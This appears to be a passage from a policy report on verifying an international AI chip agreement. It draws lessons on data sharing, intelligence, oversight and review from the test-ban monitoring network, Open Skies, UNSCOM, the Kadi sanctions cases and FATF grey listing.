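- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and lists the events it finds. Every state that has signed the treaty can get both the raw data and the analysis. The treaty leaves members, not the centre's staff, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the centre, or the United States, can have its own scientists analyse the same data.

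The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, although its yield was less than a kiloton, small for a nuclear explosion, and the network was little more than half built. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in Canada, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. Ninety-four seismic stations recorded the third test, in 2013, and members had the first estimates of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it.

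Vibrations alone can't prove that an underground explosion was nuclear, because a large enough pile of ordinary explosives would produce similar ones. The proof comes from radioactive gas, which may take weeks to escape or may never reach a station. The network found none after the 2009 test, and first detected some 55 days after the 2013 test.

Shared data can also help correct a powerful government's mistakes. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside the government examined recordings from several countries and placed the event under the sea, about 130 km from the test site. By November, a panel advising the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. If only the United States had held the recordings, Russia would have found it much harder to disprove the suspicion.

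Each host country still controls the stations on its territory. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range in August 2019, several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped sending data, and a Russian official said that sending it was voluntary. Members also can't demand the inspections the treaty provides for, because it has not entered into force. The United States keeps its own detection system as well, which it can concentrate on the places that interest it most. In 2019 it said that Russia had probably conducted very small tests, a claim that could be neither confirmed nor refuted with data from the common network.

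A common network would be harder to build for AI. Other countries can detect the ground shaking from an explosion without the host's consent, but a training run sends no comparable signal across a border, so the sensors would have to be inside data centres, where the host could interfere with them. Sharing their readings would also be riskier than sharing seismic recordings, because detailed measurements of a chip's power use might help a competitor work out what its owner was doing. Members could probably share only coarse data on equal terms, such as a site's total power use, the number of chips and whether seals were intact.

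### Open Skies and the departure of its strongest members

The Open Skies Treaty gave its members equal rights to aerial photographs of one another's territory. It was signed in 1992, took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. Each member had to accept a quota of observation flights over its whole territory at 72 hours' notice. The best permitted photographs could show details about 30 cm across. The photographed country received a copy, and any other member could buy one for the cost of making it.

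A small country could therefore see the same pictures as the United States, and two governments could discuss them without revealing what their satellites could do. By 2020, members had flown more than 1,500 missions.

The Open Skies Treaty mattered least to its strongest members, which could already see more with their own satellites. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border and used its own flights to collect information on American infrastructure. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures taken over its territory to the United States. It wasn't satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021, about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty still exists, but its members can no longer use it to fly over the two countries they most wanted to watch.

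Russia's demand points to a general problem with equal access. If every member of a near-universal regime can read the raw data, any outsider can get it from a friendly member. A government deciding what the regime's sensors may record would therefore have to assume that its worst enemy would see the data.

### Allies sharing among themselves

Governments can avoid some of these problems by sharing only with close allies. The best-known group of this kind is the Five Eyes, in which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have exchanged intercepted messages and other secrets since the early Cold War. The supplying government chooses who sees what, and the members' long experience of working together makes a leak less likely.

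On 15 November 2026, ten governments in an American-led group signed the San Francisco Declaration, a step towards closer cooperation on AI security. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026; Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Canada and New Zealand, the other two members of the Five Eyes, did not sign. Taiwan did not sign either, although it belongs to Pax Silica, the wider partnership behind the declaration. According to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the partnership has 24 countries plus Taiwan and the European Union, and critics find it unfocused and centred on the United States.

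The declaration is about protecting supply chains. The signers agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. As Times of Oman describes it, the text mentions intelligence only in warning that stolen technology could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. The line closest to a promise to share intelligence is "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

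The security working group could become a place to exchange information about smuggled chips or stolen model weights, but the signers have not announced such a role. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration is political and creates no treaty-like obligations. It would be a mistake to count the declaration as an intelligence-sharing agreement.

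In a related American project, the State Department invited bids in August 2026 to build a "Silicon Highway", a system for checking sensitive cargo that would begin in Panama. It would combine shipping records, customs declarations and cargo manifests to help officials spot discrepancies. This could create a valuable record of where AI chips travel. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises the question of who would have access to the data. The project may be some way off. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated funding of $0, and as of 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

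China objected to the declaration at once. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signers of blockading the AI supply chain and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

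China's complaint identifies a real weakness in using an alliance to verify a worldwide agreement, though China also has an interest in weakening controls on the chips it wants to buy. Allies can pool what they know about China, but they can't make it declare its chips or admit inspectors. They also tend to examine their rivals more closely than one another, so their combined reports would resemble the 27 against three in the earlier example, and some might come from a single American source.

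The complaint also applies to a council of two. In June, Mao said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China would have some difficulty explaining why the draft agreement should let it read every other member's declarations without letting them read China's.

| Arrangement | Who collects | Who sees the raw data | Who decides what it means |
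|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of November 2025 | Members, the technical staff, and American and Chinese inspectors | The technical staff, the United States and China | The council, at first those two countries |
| Test ban network | Stations in 89 countries, built to common standards | Every signatory | Each state for itself |
| Open Skies | Members' aircraft | Every member that asks | Each state for itself |
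| Intelligence sharing among allies | Each ally's own services | Those the supplier chooses | Each government, often relying on the strongest |

### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created an inspection body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), that depended on a few strong members for intelligence. Its job was to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to help the IAEA with the nuclear programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, the UN expected this to go quickly, but Iraq undermined the inspections from the beginning.

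UNSCOM had no satellites or spies, so the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it and governments lent it specialists. One was Scott Ritter, who told the Yale-UN Oral History (1998) that he joined in September 1991, just after leaving active service as a US Marine intelligence officer. Jacobs, in *UNSCOM*, calls the commission a UN intelligence organisation and finds this ironic, since people associate the UN with impartiality and intelligence with national interests.

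With this help, inspectors uncovered weapons programmes that Iraq had hidden. In June 1991 American intelligence led them to lorries carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium that Iraq had not declared. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors still photographed the lorries. For four years Iraq also denied having had a biological weapons programme. Then UNSCOM, reportedly with Israeli help, traced imports of about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, and after a senior official defected in August it admitted putting them into weapons. UNSCOM also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents.

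Iraq became better at hiding things, and the inspectors began to eavesdrop. In 1995 Ritter proposed that Israel supply radio scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, approved these "special collection missions" in 1996, according to a press article republished by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq. The inspectors soon mapped the frequencies used by Iraq's special security forces and intercepted their messages.

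The units suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the same recording could help an inspector find a document and help a foreign government find Saddam. Ekéus said that in early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also yield information useful for tracking Saddam.

UNSCOM also depended on others to interpret its recordings. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a publication strongly opposed to American policy, Ekéus complained to the CIA's director in September 1996 that the agency was not sharing the results of the monitoring. The commission's inspectors took the risks in Baghdad, but the United States, as the strongest member, decided how much they could learn from the monitoring.

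By 1998 some of those involved questioned whom the operation served. Ritter told Vest and Madsen (1999) that he had been instructed to ask Australia for a collection specialist, who arrived in Baghdad that July. The Australian soon confided that he was handling a great deal of data and never heard whether any of it was useful. He said that, in his experience, this was a "massive intelligence collection operation" that went beyond UNSCOM's proper work. Ritter's account should be read with some caution because he had resigned in August 1998 after quarrelling with the American government.

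*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) offers evidence that is harder to dismiss. Citing US government employees and documents, the Washington Post article reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and spying equipment in the UN's teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. UNSCOM gained nothing from the operation. The American government had previously admitted only to eavesdropping in cooperation with UNSCOM to find hidden weapons. According to accounts from the time, some of the equipment was hidden in the relays that carried pictures from the UN's monitoring cameras.

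Newspapers reported the story in January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days. The Arms Control Association summarised reports that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped the United States choose targets, and thought the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. According to press reports collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop. Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus, flatly denied that his inspectors were spies. If Gellman's account of the secret operation is accurate, Butler may have believed his denial was true.

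Iraq had long made the same accusation. *The US Interest-Directed Spying Activities of the Special Commission*, a list of charges that appears to be Iraqi, alleges that UNSCOM had been gathering information about the army, the Republican Guard and the special security forces since 1991. Iraq had used such charges as an excuse to obstruct inspectors, and many governments had discounted them, but after January 1999 they could no longer do so. According to Moghadam's summary, a speaker at a Washington forum blamed Iraqi obstruction for forcing UNSCOM to take such measures, but concluded that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process".

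The spying was only one reason UNSCOM failed. Its inspectors had left Iraq before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let them back. The Security Council was also divided, and de Messieres reports the view that shaky political support was UNSCOM's main weakness. But the revelations made it very hard to argue that UNSCOM should return. The council replaced it in December 1999, and weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. During the four years without inspections, foreign governments had to guess what Iraq was doing, and the American guess was badly wrong.

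An AI regime would be open to the same kind of abuse. A sensor that checks for banned training has to be close to the chips, as UNSCOM's cameras were close to Iraqi factories, and only a few countries could build a good one. If an American or Chinese supplier hid a transmitter in it, the device could leak military secrets or a company's best algorithms. If even one such transmitter were discovered, every member would have an excuse to remove its sensors.

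### Reducing the imbalance

UNSCOM's successor tried to be more independent of governments. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments, which paid them. Its head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them anything in return. This made the organisation harder to use for spying, but it still needed intelligence services to tell it where to look. Blix said in 2003 that the inspectors had visited many sites suggested by these services and found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. The tips were poor because the weapons no longer existed, and the inspectors' independence helped them report what they had found.

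A central body for AI could adopt both rules and put analysts from rival countries on the same team. Each analyst could write a separate assessment before seeing the others', and the final report could include any dissent. A Brazilian or Kenyan analyst might notice an innocent explanation that an American and a Chinese colleague had both missed. But a mixed team can only analyse the reports it receives, so it could not correct for computing clusters that a powerful state withheld from those reports. UNSCOM's teams were also international, but one government still hid its own people and equipment among them.

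Checking the equipment might help more. The supplier could deliver ten identical sensors, and the inspected state could take apart five chosen at random and install the rest. If all ten contained a hidden transmitter, experts should find it. If only one did, the state would have an even chance of finding it, which might be enough to deter a supplier with a reputation to lose. A small country would need to borrow experts, preferably from a rival of the supplier.

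Training could reduce that dependence. The test ban organisation trains scientists from developing countries and gives them software for analysing its data, so a government with a few seismologists can form its own opinion of a suspicious event. AI analysts would be harder to train and keep, because the skills go out of date quickly and companies pay much more than governments. Several countries could share a regional centre, though they would have to trust one another's analysts.

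Public satellite images are the cheapest way to give all members evidence they can examine. The central body could buy images of every declared data centre a few times a year and send them to all members, along with the measurements behind its estimates. The images would add to the open maps that researchers already publish and make it harder for a powerful state to exaggerate a rival's construction or ignore an ally's.

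However, governments can restrict sales by the companies that offer the best pictures. When the United States cut off intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, it also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images through an American government programme. A central body would therefore need contracts with suppliers in several countries, ideally including the United States and China. Even then, the pictures would mainly show large buildings. A small member could check that a new hall had appeared where a great power had declared one, but would still depend on inspectors or foreign intelligence to learn what the chips inside were being used for.

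## Who can hold the regime to account

A country that relies on foreign inspectors and spies needs a way to find out whether they are doing the job honestly and to respond if they aren't. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) breaks accountability down into a standard of conduct, information about whether someone has met it, and a sanction if they haven't. Whoever applies the sanction must also have a recognised right to do so. A great power that gets an inspector dismissed because it dislikes his findings is therefore not holding him to account, even though it has imposed a sanction.

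On the delegation view, the right to hold an organisation to account should belong to those who gave it power, such as the governments that set it up and pay for it. On the participation view, it should belong to the people its decisions affect. Voters in a democracy belong to both groups, but an international organisation can do a lot of harm to people who had no part in creating it. For example, a Malaysian company that the central body wrongly accused of hiding chips would have no vote on the body's budget or leadership.

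Since there is no world electorate, Grant and Keohane list seven substitutes. Superiors can discipline officials, member states can supervise an organisation, funders can withhold money, courts can enforce rules, investors and customers can leave, similar organisations can refuse to cooperate, and the public can lose respect. Nearly all of these work badly if nobody outside the organisation knows what it did.

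### What secrecy removes

Secrecy would do different damage in each of the regime's four main relationships:

| Who answers to whom | Standard | Information | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members to each other | Clear for declarations, missing for shared intelligence | Largely removed | Weakened, because the accuser can't show its evidence |
| Central body to its members | Clear | Removed for the evidence behind findings | Strong, but easy to misuse |
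| Intelligence services to their parliaments and courts | National law, where there is any | Removed for anything from abroad | Strong |
| The regime to the people and companies it accuses | Often unknown to the accused | Removed | Missing, mainly because of legal immunity |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members must give each other accurate declarations but don't have to share their intelligence. A member that hides evidence of an ally's secret cluster therefore breaks no rule. A duty to share would hardly help, because the other members don't know what that member knows and couldn't tell when it was withholding evidence.

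The problem is most serious when one member attacks another's data centre, which the draft allows as a last resort. The attacker must publish a statement when the attack begins, or "as soon as security permits", giving the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker doesn't have to publish evidence that the target was breaking the rules. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

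The central body's members could punish it severely by cutting its funding or replacing its head. But they would see its conclusions without the evidence, so they couldn't tell whether those conclusions were wrong and might punish it for ones they disliked. Something similar happened in 2002, when the United States accused José Bustani, head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement and persuaded the organisation's members to dismiss him. Bustani attributed his dismissal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated the American case for war. The following year, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the dismissal was unlawful.

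An accused company would be in the weakest position. It might not know how much proof the central body requires or what evidence the body has. It probably couldn't sue the body either, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Even with more openness, the company would still need a court or reviewer with the power to correct a mistake.

### Services and their own overseers

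Parliaments and courts have more power over an intelligence service than any foreign government does, because they can cut its budget, change its powers or prosecute its staff. But they need laws to apply, and Privacy International's *Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2019) found that most countries had no legislation on intelligence sharing.

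Even where such laws exist, originator control can shut overseers out, because a service can argue that its own parliament is a third party and needs the supplier's consent to see the intelligence. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that services use the rule to keep overseers from seeing anything about international cooperation. The German government once refused to give information to a parliamentary inquiry because it had promised the United States secrecy, and the inquiry's legal challenge failed.

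Sanctions don't achieve much when overseers lack information. In the early 1990s, Norwegians learned that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had been working in Norway with the security police. The head of the security police had to resign, but the parliamentary overseers still learned little about the relationship with Mossad.

Governments don't have to read the rule this way. In Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden, an overseer doesn't count as a third party, according to the European report's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. Even there, overseers see only one end of an exchange. The Dutch overseer complained that it often couldn't tell whether a foreign service had collected its data lawfully. In the section *Legality in case of international intelligence cooperation*, one of the agency's interviewees calls this an "accountability gap",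 because every overseer watches its own national service and nobody watches the cooperation as a whole.

A central body would widen this gap. Suppose one country's service breaks its own law by hacking a cloud company, and reports what it finds to the central body. A second country then uses that information to stop the company from buying chips. The first country's overseer might discover the hacking but not that it led to the chip ban, while the second country's overseer would know about the ban but not the hacking. The central body might know both, but no parliament oversees it.

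Better records would help a little. In a handbook for DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the oversight of security services, Born, Leigh and Wills recommend laws that require services to record their exchanges with foreign partners and to tell overseers about their cooperation agreements. Croatia, Estonia, Germany and Hungary already require such records. In an AI regime, each service could log every report it sent to or received from the central body, and its overseer could read the log without learning who the sources were.

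### Overseers who work together

Overseers have also tried cooperating across borders, as the intelligence services do. The Five Eyes countries set up the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC), which has seven member offices, according to IGIS New Zealand's *Who we cooperate with*. The members include Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and the inspector general for the American intelligence agencies. The charter published by FIORC (2024) lets them exchange views, compare methods and look for areas where the law permits them to cooperate on reviews and share results. They must meet in person at least once a year. They agreed on revised terms of reference in London in October 2025, according to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025).

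The council is useful as a professional network, but it has no power over any service. FIORC's charter isn't legally binding, and none of its listed purposes lets the council demand a file or investigate an exchange between two members' services. Its members also differ in how independent they are of the governments they oversee. The US president can dismiss the American inspector general, for example.

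From 2015, overseers in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's services exchanged information about people who had left to fight in foreign wars, and they compared methods as they worked. But the law didn't let them show each other secret material, even about exchanges their services had made with one another. In a joint statement in 2018, they argued that overseers should be able to discuss whatever the services had already shared.

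An AI regime could accept this modest request from the start. If the French and Japanese services have both seen a report, letting their overseers discuss it reveals nothing new to either government. The main drawback is that a few more people would read the report. The change would not create oversight in members such as China, where no independent body oversees the services, and those members might object that openness about exchanges would be one-sided.

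### Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed large American and British surveillance programmes. Campaign groups and journalists challenged the British programmes, which led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). They worried, among other things, that Britain could get around its own laws by asking the United States for messages that British services couldn't lawfully intercept.

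The court set conditions for both requesting and sending intercepts. A country that requests foreign intercepts needs clear legal rules about when it may do so, and those rules must prevent it from using a partner to evade its own law. It also needs safeguards for examining, storing, passing on and deleting the material it receives. A country that sends intercepts abroad must set out in law when it may do so. It must also make sure that the recipient can store the material securely and limit its further disclosure, although the recipient's protections need not match the sender's. Transfers require independent control, and confidential journalistic material needs extra protection.

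The court found unanimously that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy. But by 12 votes to five it accepted the British rules for requesting foreign intercepts, according to CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Four of the dissenting judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), thought material requested from abroad should have safeguards like those the court had just demanded for a government's own bulk interception. On the same day, the court ruled against Sweden partly because Swedish law didn't require the intelligence service to consider privacy before sending material to foreign partners.

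These conditions could cause trouble for the draft AI agreement. If a European service gave the central body an engineer's intercepted messages, the body would have to pass them unfiltered to the United States and China. The European government would probably have to satisfy itself that both countries would store the messages safely and limit who else saw them, which would be hard in China's case. But the judgment binds only the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, and it protects privacy rather than fairness between states. It would be of little use to a company harmed by a misread satellite picture.

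### The Kadi case

A Saudi businessman, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, brought the best-known challenge to an international decision based on secret evidence. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put him on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the European Union did so by passing a regulation. Nobody showed him any evidence, and no court could hear a challenge to the UN committee, so he sued the European Union.

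In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. It held that the EU had to respect basic rights even when carrying out a Security Council decision. Kadi was entitled to know the reasons for the freeze, respond to them, and have a court review them. The court gave the EU three months to fix the problem. The EU obtained a short summary of the reasons from the UN committee, passed it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept him on its list, and he sued again.

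The Court of Justice decided the second case in his favour in 2013 and explained how judges should treat secret evidence. The authorities must support at least one sufficiently serious reason for the listing with evidence. They may withhold evidence from the accused for security reasons, but secrecy doesn't justify withholding it from the judges. The judges decide how much the accused needs to see, and a summary may be enough. If the authorities won't show the judges the evidence, the judges have to decide without it.

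The EU lost because it had no evidence to show. It had received the committee's summary but not the underlying intelligence, which stayed with the governments that had supplied it. One allegation was too vague for Kadi to answer. He had denied the others in detail, and the EU could not rebut him.

An AI regime would face the same problem. Suppose the central body announced that a company was running a hidden cluster, and the EU stopped the company from buying chips. If the company sued, the judges would ask the EU for evidence that the central body had not shared because of originator control. The regime would need to arrange in advance for some courts to see its files, or accept that European courts might strike down penalties based on those files.

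### The sanctions ombudsperson

After the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to review people's requests to come off the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The ombudsperson asks whether there is still a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was ombudsperson at the time, describes the process in *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024).

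The ombudsperson first collects information from governments, which took six months in most recent cases. He then spends at least two months in dialogue with the person on the list, usually including an interview, before sending the committee a report with a recommendation. If he recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. This reversal of the usual voting rule gives the ombudsperson much of his power, because a single government can't keep a name on the list just by objecting in the committee.

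Governments can show the ombudsperson classified material under agreements that settle in advance how he may use it. By March 2025 the office had 22 such agreements or arrangements, and one for a single occasion (Malanjum 2025, *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*). The 22 cover at most about one in nine UN members. Some governments will discuss sensitive security information only in person, so he often has to travel to their capitals. He must respect any restrictions they set. Since 2024 the person on the list has received the full report with security-sensitive passages removed, instead of only a summary.

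By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole process. It granted 72 requests and refused 33, removing 67 people and 28 organisations or companies from the list. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* shows that the committee removed one more name that June. Kadi was removed in October 2012, after 11 years on the list.

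A success rate of more than two thirds suggests that the list contained many names that governments could no longer justify. But it isn't the list's error rate, because people with good cases are more likely to apply, and someone who did support Al-Qaida in 2001 may have stopped long ago. The ombudsperson judges only whether a listing is justified now, so a successful applicant doesn't get a ruling that the original accusation was false. A company that had lost its customers because of a mistaken report about hidden chips would want that ruling, and probably compensation.

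The process also depends heavily on governments. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states didn't answer the ombudsperson's questions. Malanjum has reminded governments that they shouldn't try to influence him towards a particular result. If a government lets him read secret information but not disclose it, he can't ask the applicant for an innocent explanation for it.

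Malanjum's own position was surprisingly weak. He worked on a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget being approved, and in one case a shortage of cash forced him to cancel interviews. The committee extended his deadline by two months, and he made the trip in that time, once money was available. In November 2023 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) warned the committee that such problems could make the process lose the recognition it had gained from regional courts. Malanjum could have served until February 2027, but in March 2025 he announced that he would leave that October. Reform was also slow because the committee had no chair to discuss it with. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the Security Council had the same trouble the next year, when its members still hadn't agreed by August on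 who would lead its committees.

The process would also be too slow for AI. Lionel Dumont's name came off the list in February 2025, almost 14 months after the ombudsperson sent his case to the committee. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, rivals' algorithms would have become about 3.6 times as efficient in that time. A company without access to new chips might fail before it won its case. A reviewer of AI cases would need a deadline of weeks and the power to suspend a penalty if the accusing government didn't reply.

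### How much has to be public

Many political theorists think that an international organisation must be quite open to be legitimate. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes one such standard, under which an organisation should have the consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, and let outsiders monitor what it does and revise its goals and procedures. The last condition is partly practical, since outsiders may notice mistakes that staff have missed. For example, a central body that published its reasons for suspecting a building might hear from an engineer who knew that the chips inside were broken.

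The opposing argument is that governments share less when they expect publication. Malanjum saw merit in both arguments when he considered publishing his reports on people who had been removed from the list. Publication would show the public how he reasoned, but governments might refuse to help with future cases if a successful application could make their information public. He recommended publishing only redacted versions. That is sensible, but it would leave the refused cases secret, and those are the ones in which an unfair decision would still be doing harm.

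The argument from legitimacy is much weaker when a few trusted outsiders can read the organisation's files than when nobody independent can see the evidence. Britain has used such outsiders since 1997 in deportation cases that involve secret intelligence. A lawyer with a security clearance, called a special advocate, reads the secret evidence and argues for the accused, but usually can't discuss the case with them afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the accused must learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

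A company accused of hiding chips could learn, for example, that the allegation concerned about 3,000 H100s in a particular building in March. It could then produce invoices or invite a visit, without learning that an electrician had reported it. This wouldn't work if the location alone identified the electrician. The reviewers would then have to choose between protecting the source and giving the company a fair hearing. If they protected the source, the regime shouldn't penalize the company on that evidence alone.

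Cleared reviewers add little to the risk of a leak. In the earlier example, where each reader had a 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the risk with 22 readers was 20 percent. Adding three reviewers would raise it to 22 percent. The supplier's expected gain from sharing would fall only from about 1.8 to 1.7, so the supplier would still share.

Choosing the reviewers would be harder. The United States wouldn't want a serving Chinese official to read its secrets, and China would distrust a panel of American allies. Retired judges from countries with no large AI industry might be acceptable to both. The central body would have to give them security clearance itself and pay them under fixed-term contracts that no member could shorten. The reviewers should also be able to order a correction or compensation, because a reviewer who can only write a confidential opinion has no way to enforce it.

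Delayed publication would let everyone else check the reviewers' work eventually. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a file today would cause its supplier 12 units of harm, that this harm halves every three years, and that publication is worth 3 units to the other members. The file should stay closed for six years, until the harm has fallen to 3 units. But the right delay depends on the source. A commercial satellite picture could be published almost immediately, while an informant who still works at the same laboratory may be in as much danger after six years as at the start. The reviewers could therefore set a date for each file and require the supplier to justify any extension.

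After six years, the officials responsible may have retired and the accused company may have closed, but publication could still damage the reputation of a government that had supplied false reports. The central body could respond sooner, since its analysts could give less weight to that government's next report as soon as the reviewers found the first one false.

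## How existing regimes score their members

A reviewer with access to secret files can judge one accusation at a time, but governments also want to know which members generally keep the rules. Several international bodies try to show this with scores, yearly findings or counts of reports. An AI regime could copy any of these systems, but governments have learned to exploit weaknesses in all of them.

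### Marks for laws and marks for results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets global standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories accept reviews by the FATF or its regional partners.

In an FATF review, officials from other governments read a country's laws and visit for about two weeks, with help from the FATF's staff. They give the country 40 ratings for technical compliance, which show whether it has the right rules, and 11 for effectiveness, which show whether those rules lead to results such as convictions for money laundering. The members then discuss the report and adopt it together.

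The system's best feature is its separate marks for rules and effectiveness. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 percent in 2012. But among 120 countries, 52 percent had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies and only 9 percent identified them effectively, a gap that a single combined mark would have mostly hidden.

A country with poor marks normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may put it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, commonly called the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June, including Kenya, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. A government on the list has promised to fix specific deficiencies by agreed dates, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026).

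Monaco had been on the FATF's grey list since June 2024. Two years later its reforms passed a preliminary check, but assessors still had to confirm them on site, as Tanti reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). The FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A shorter black list still contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to examine business with Myanmar more closely.

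Most of the punishment for being on the FATF's grey list comes from banks and investors. The FATF doesn't ask them to apply stricter checks to listed countries, but regulators often tell them to pay attention to the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), for example, encourages firms to consider the list when they assess the risk of a customer or transaction.

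There is good evidence that the list changes laws. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on the list passed laws against terrorist financing faster than other countries did, largely because they feared how banks and investors would react.

The evidence on capital flows is more mixed. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund study of 89 developing and emerging economies, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a grey listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. But Collin, Cook and Soramäki used records of payments between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments and sent as many as before. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no clear effect on international banking flows in 2017. These studies cover different periods and kinds of money, so they don't directly contradict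 each other. A country with weak institutions may also lose investors for reasons unrelated to the list.

None of this shows whether criminals launder less money. Findley, Nielson and Sharman came closer to testing behaviour in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,000 emails asking firms that set up companies for one that nobody could trace to its owner. Firms in tax havens demanded proper identification more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. This fits the idea that pressure works, since governments had threatened the havens with blacklists for years, but never the United States.

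### Biological weapons reports

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members instead agreed in 1986 to send each other yearly reports, called confidence-building measures. The reports cover high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

Participation is easy to count, and it has improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives 106 reports for 2023 and 113 for 2024. The 2024 figure is about 60 percent of the convention's 187 members that year. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, told a meeting in August 2025 that 35 members had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020, according to a United Nations transcript (2025). But only 63 had reported in each of the previous six years.

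Each government decides whether the public can read its report. Feakes's unit had received 102 reports for 2025 by the time he spoke, and governments had restricted 65 percent of them to other members. The public could therefore read about 36 reports from a convention that then had 189 members.

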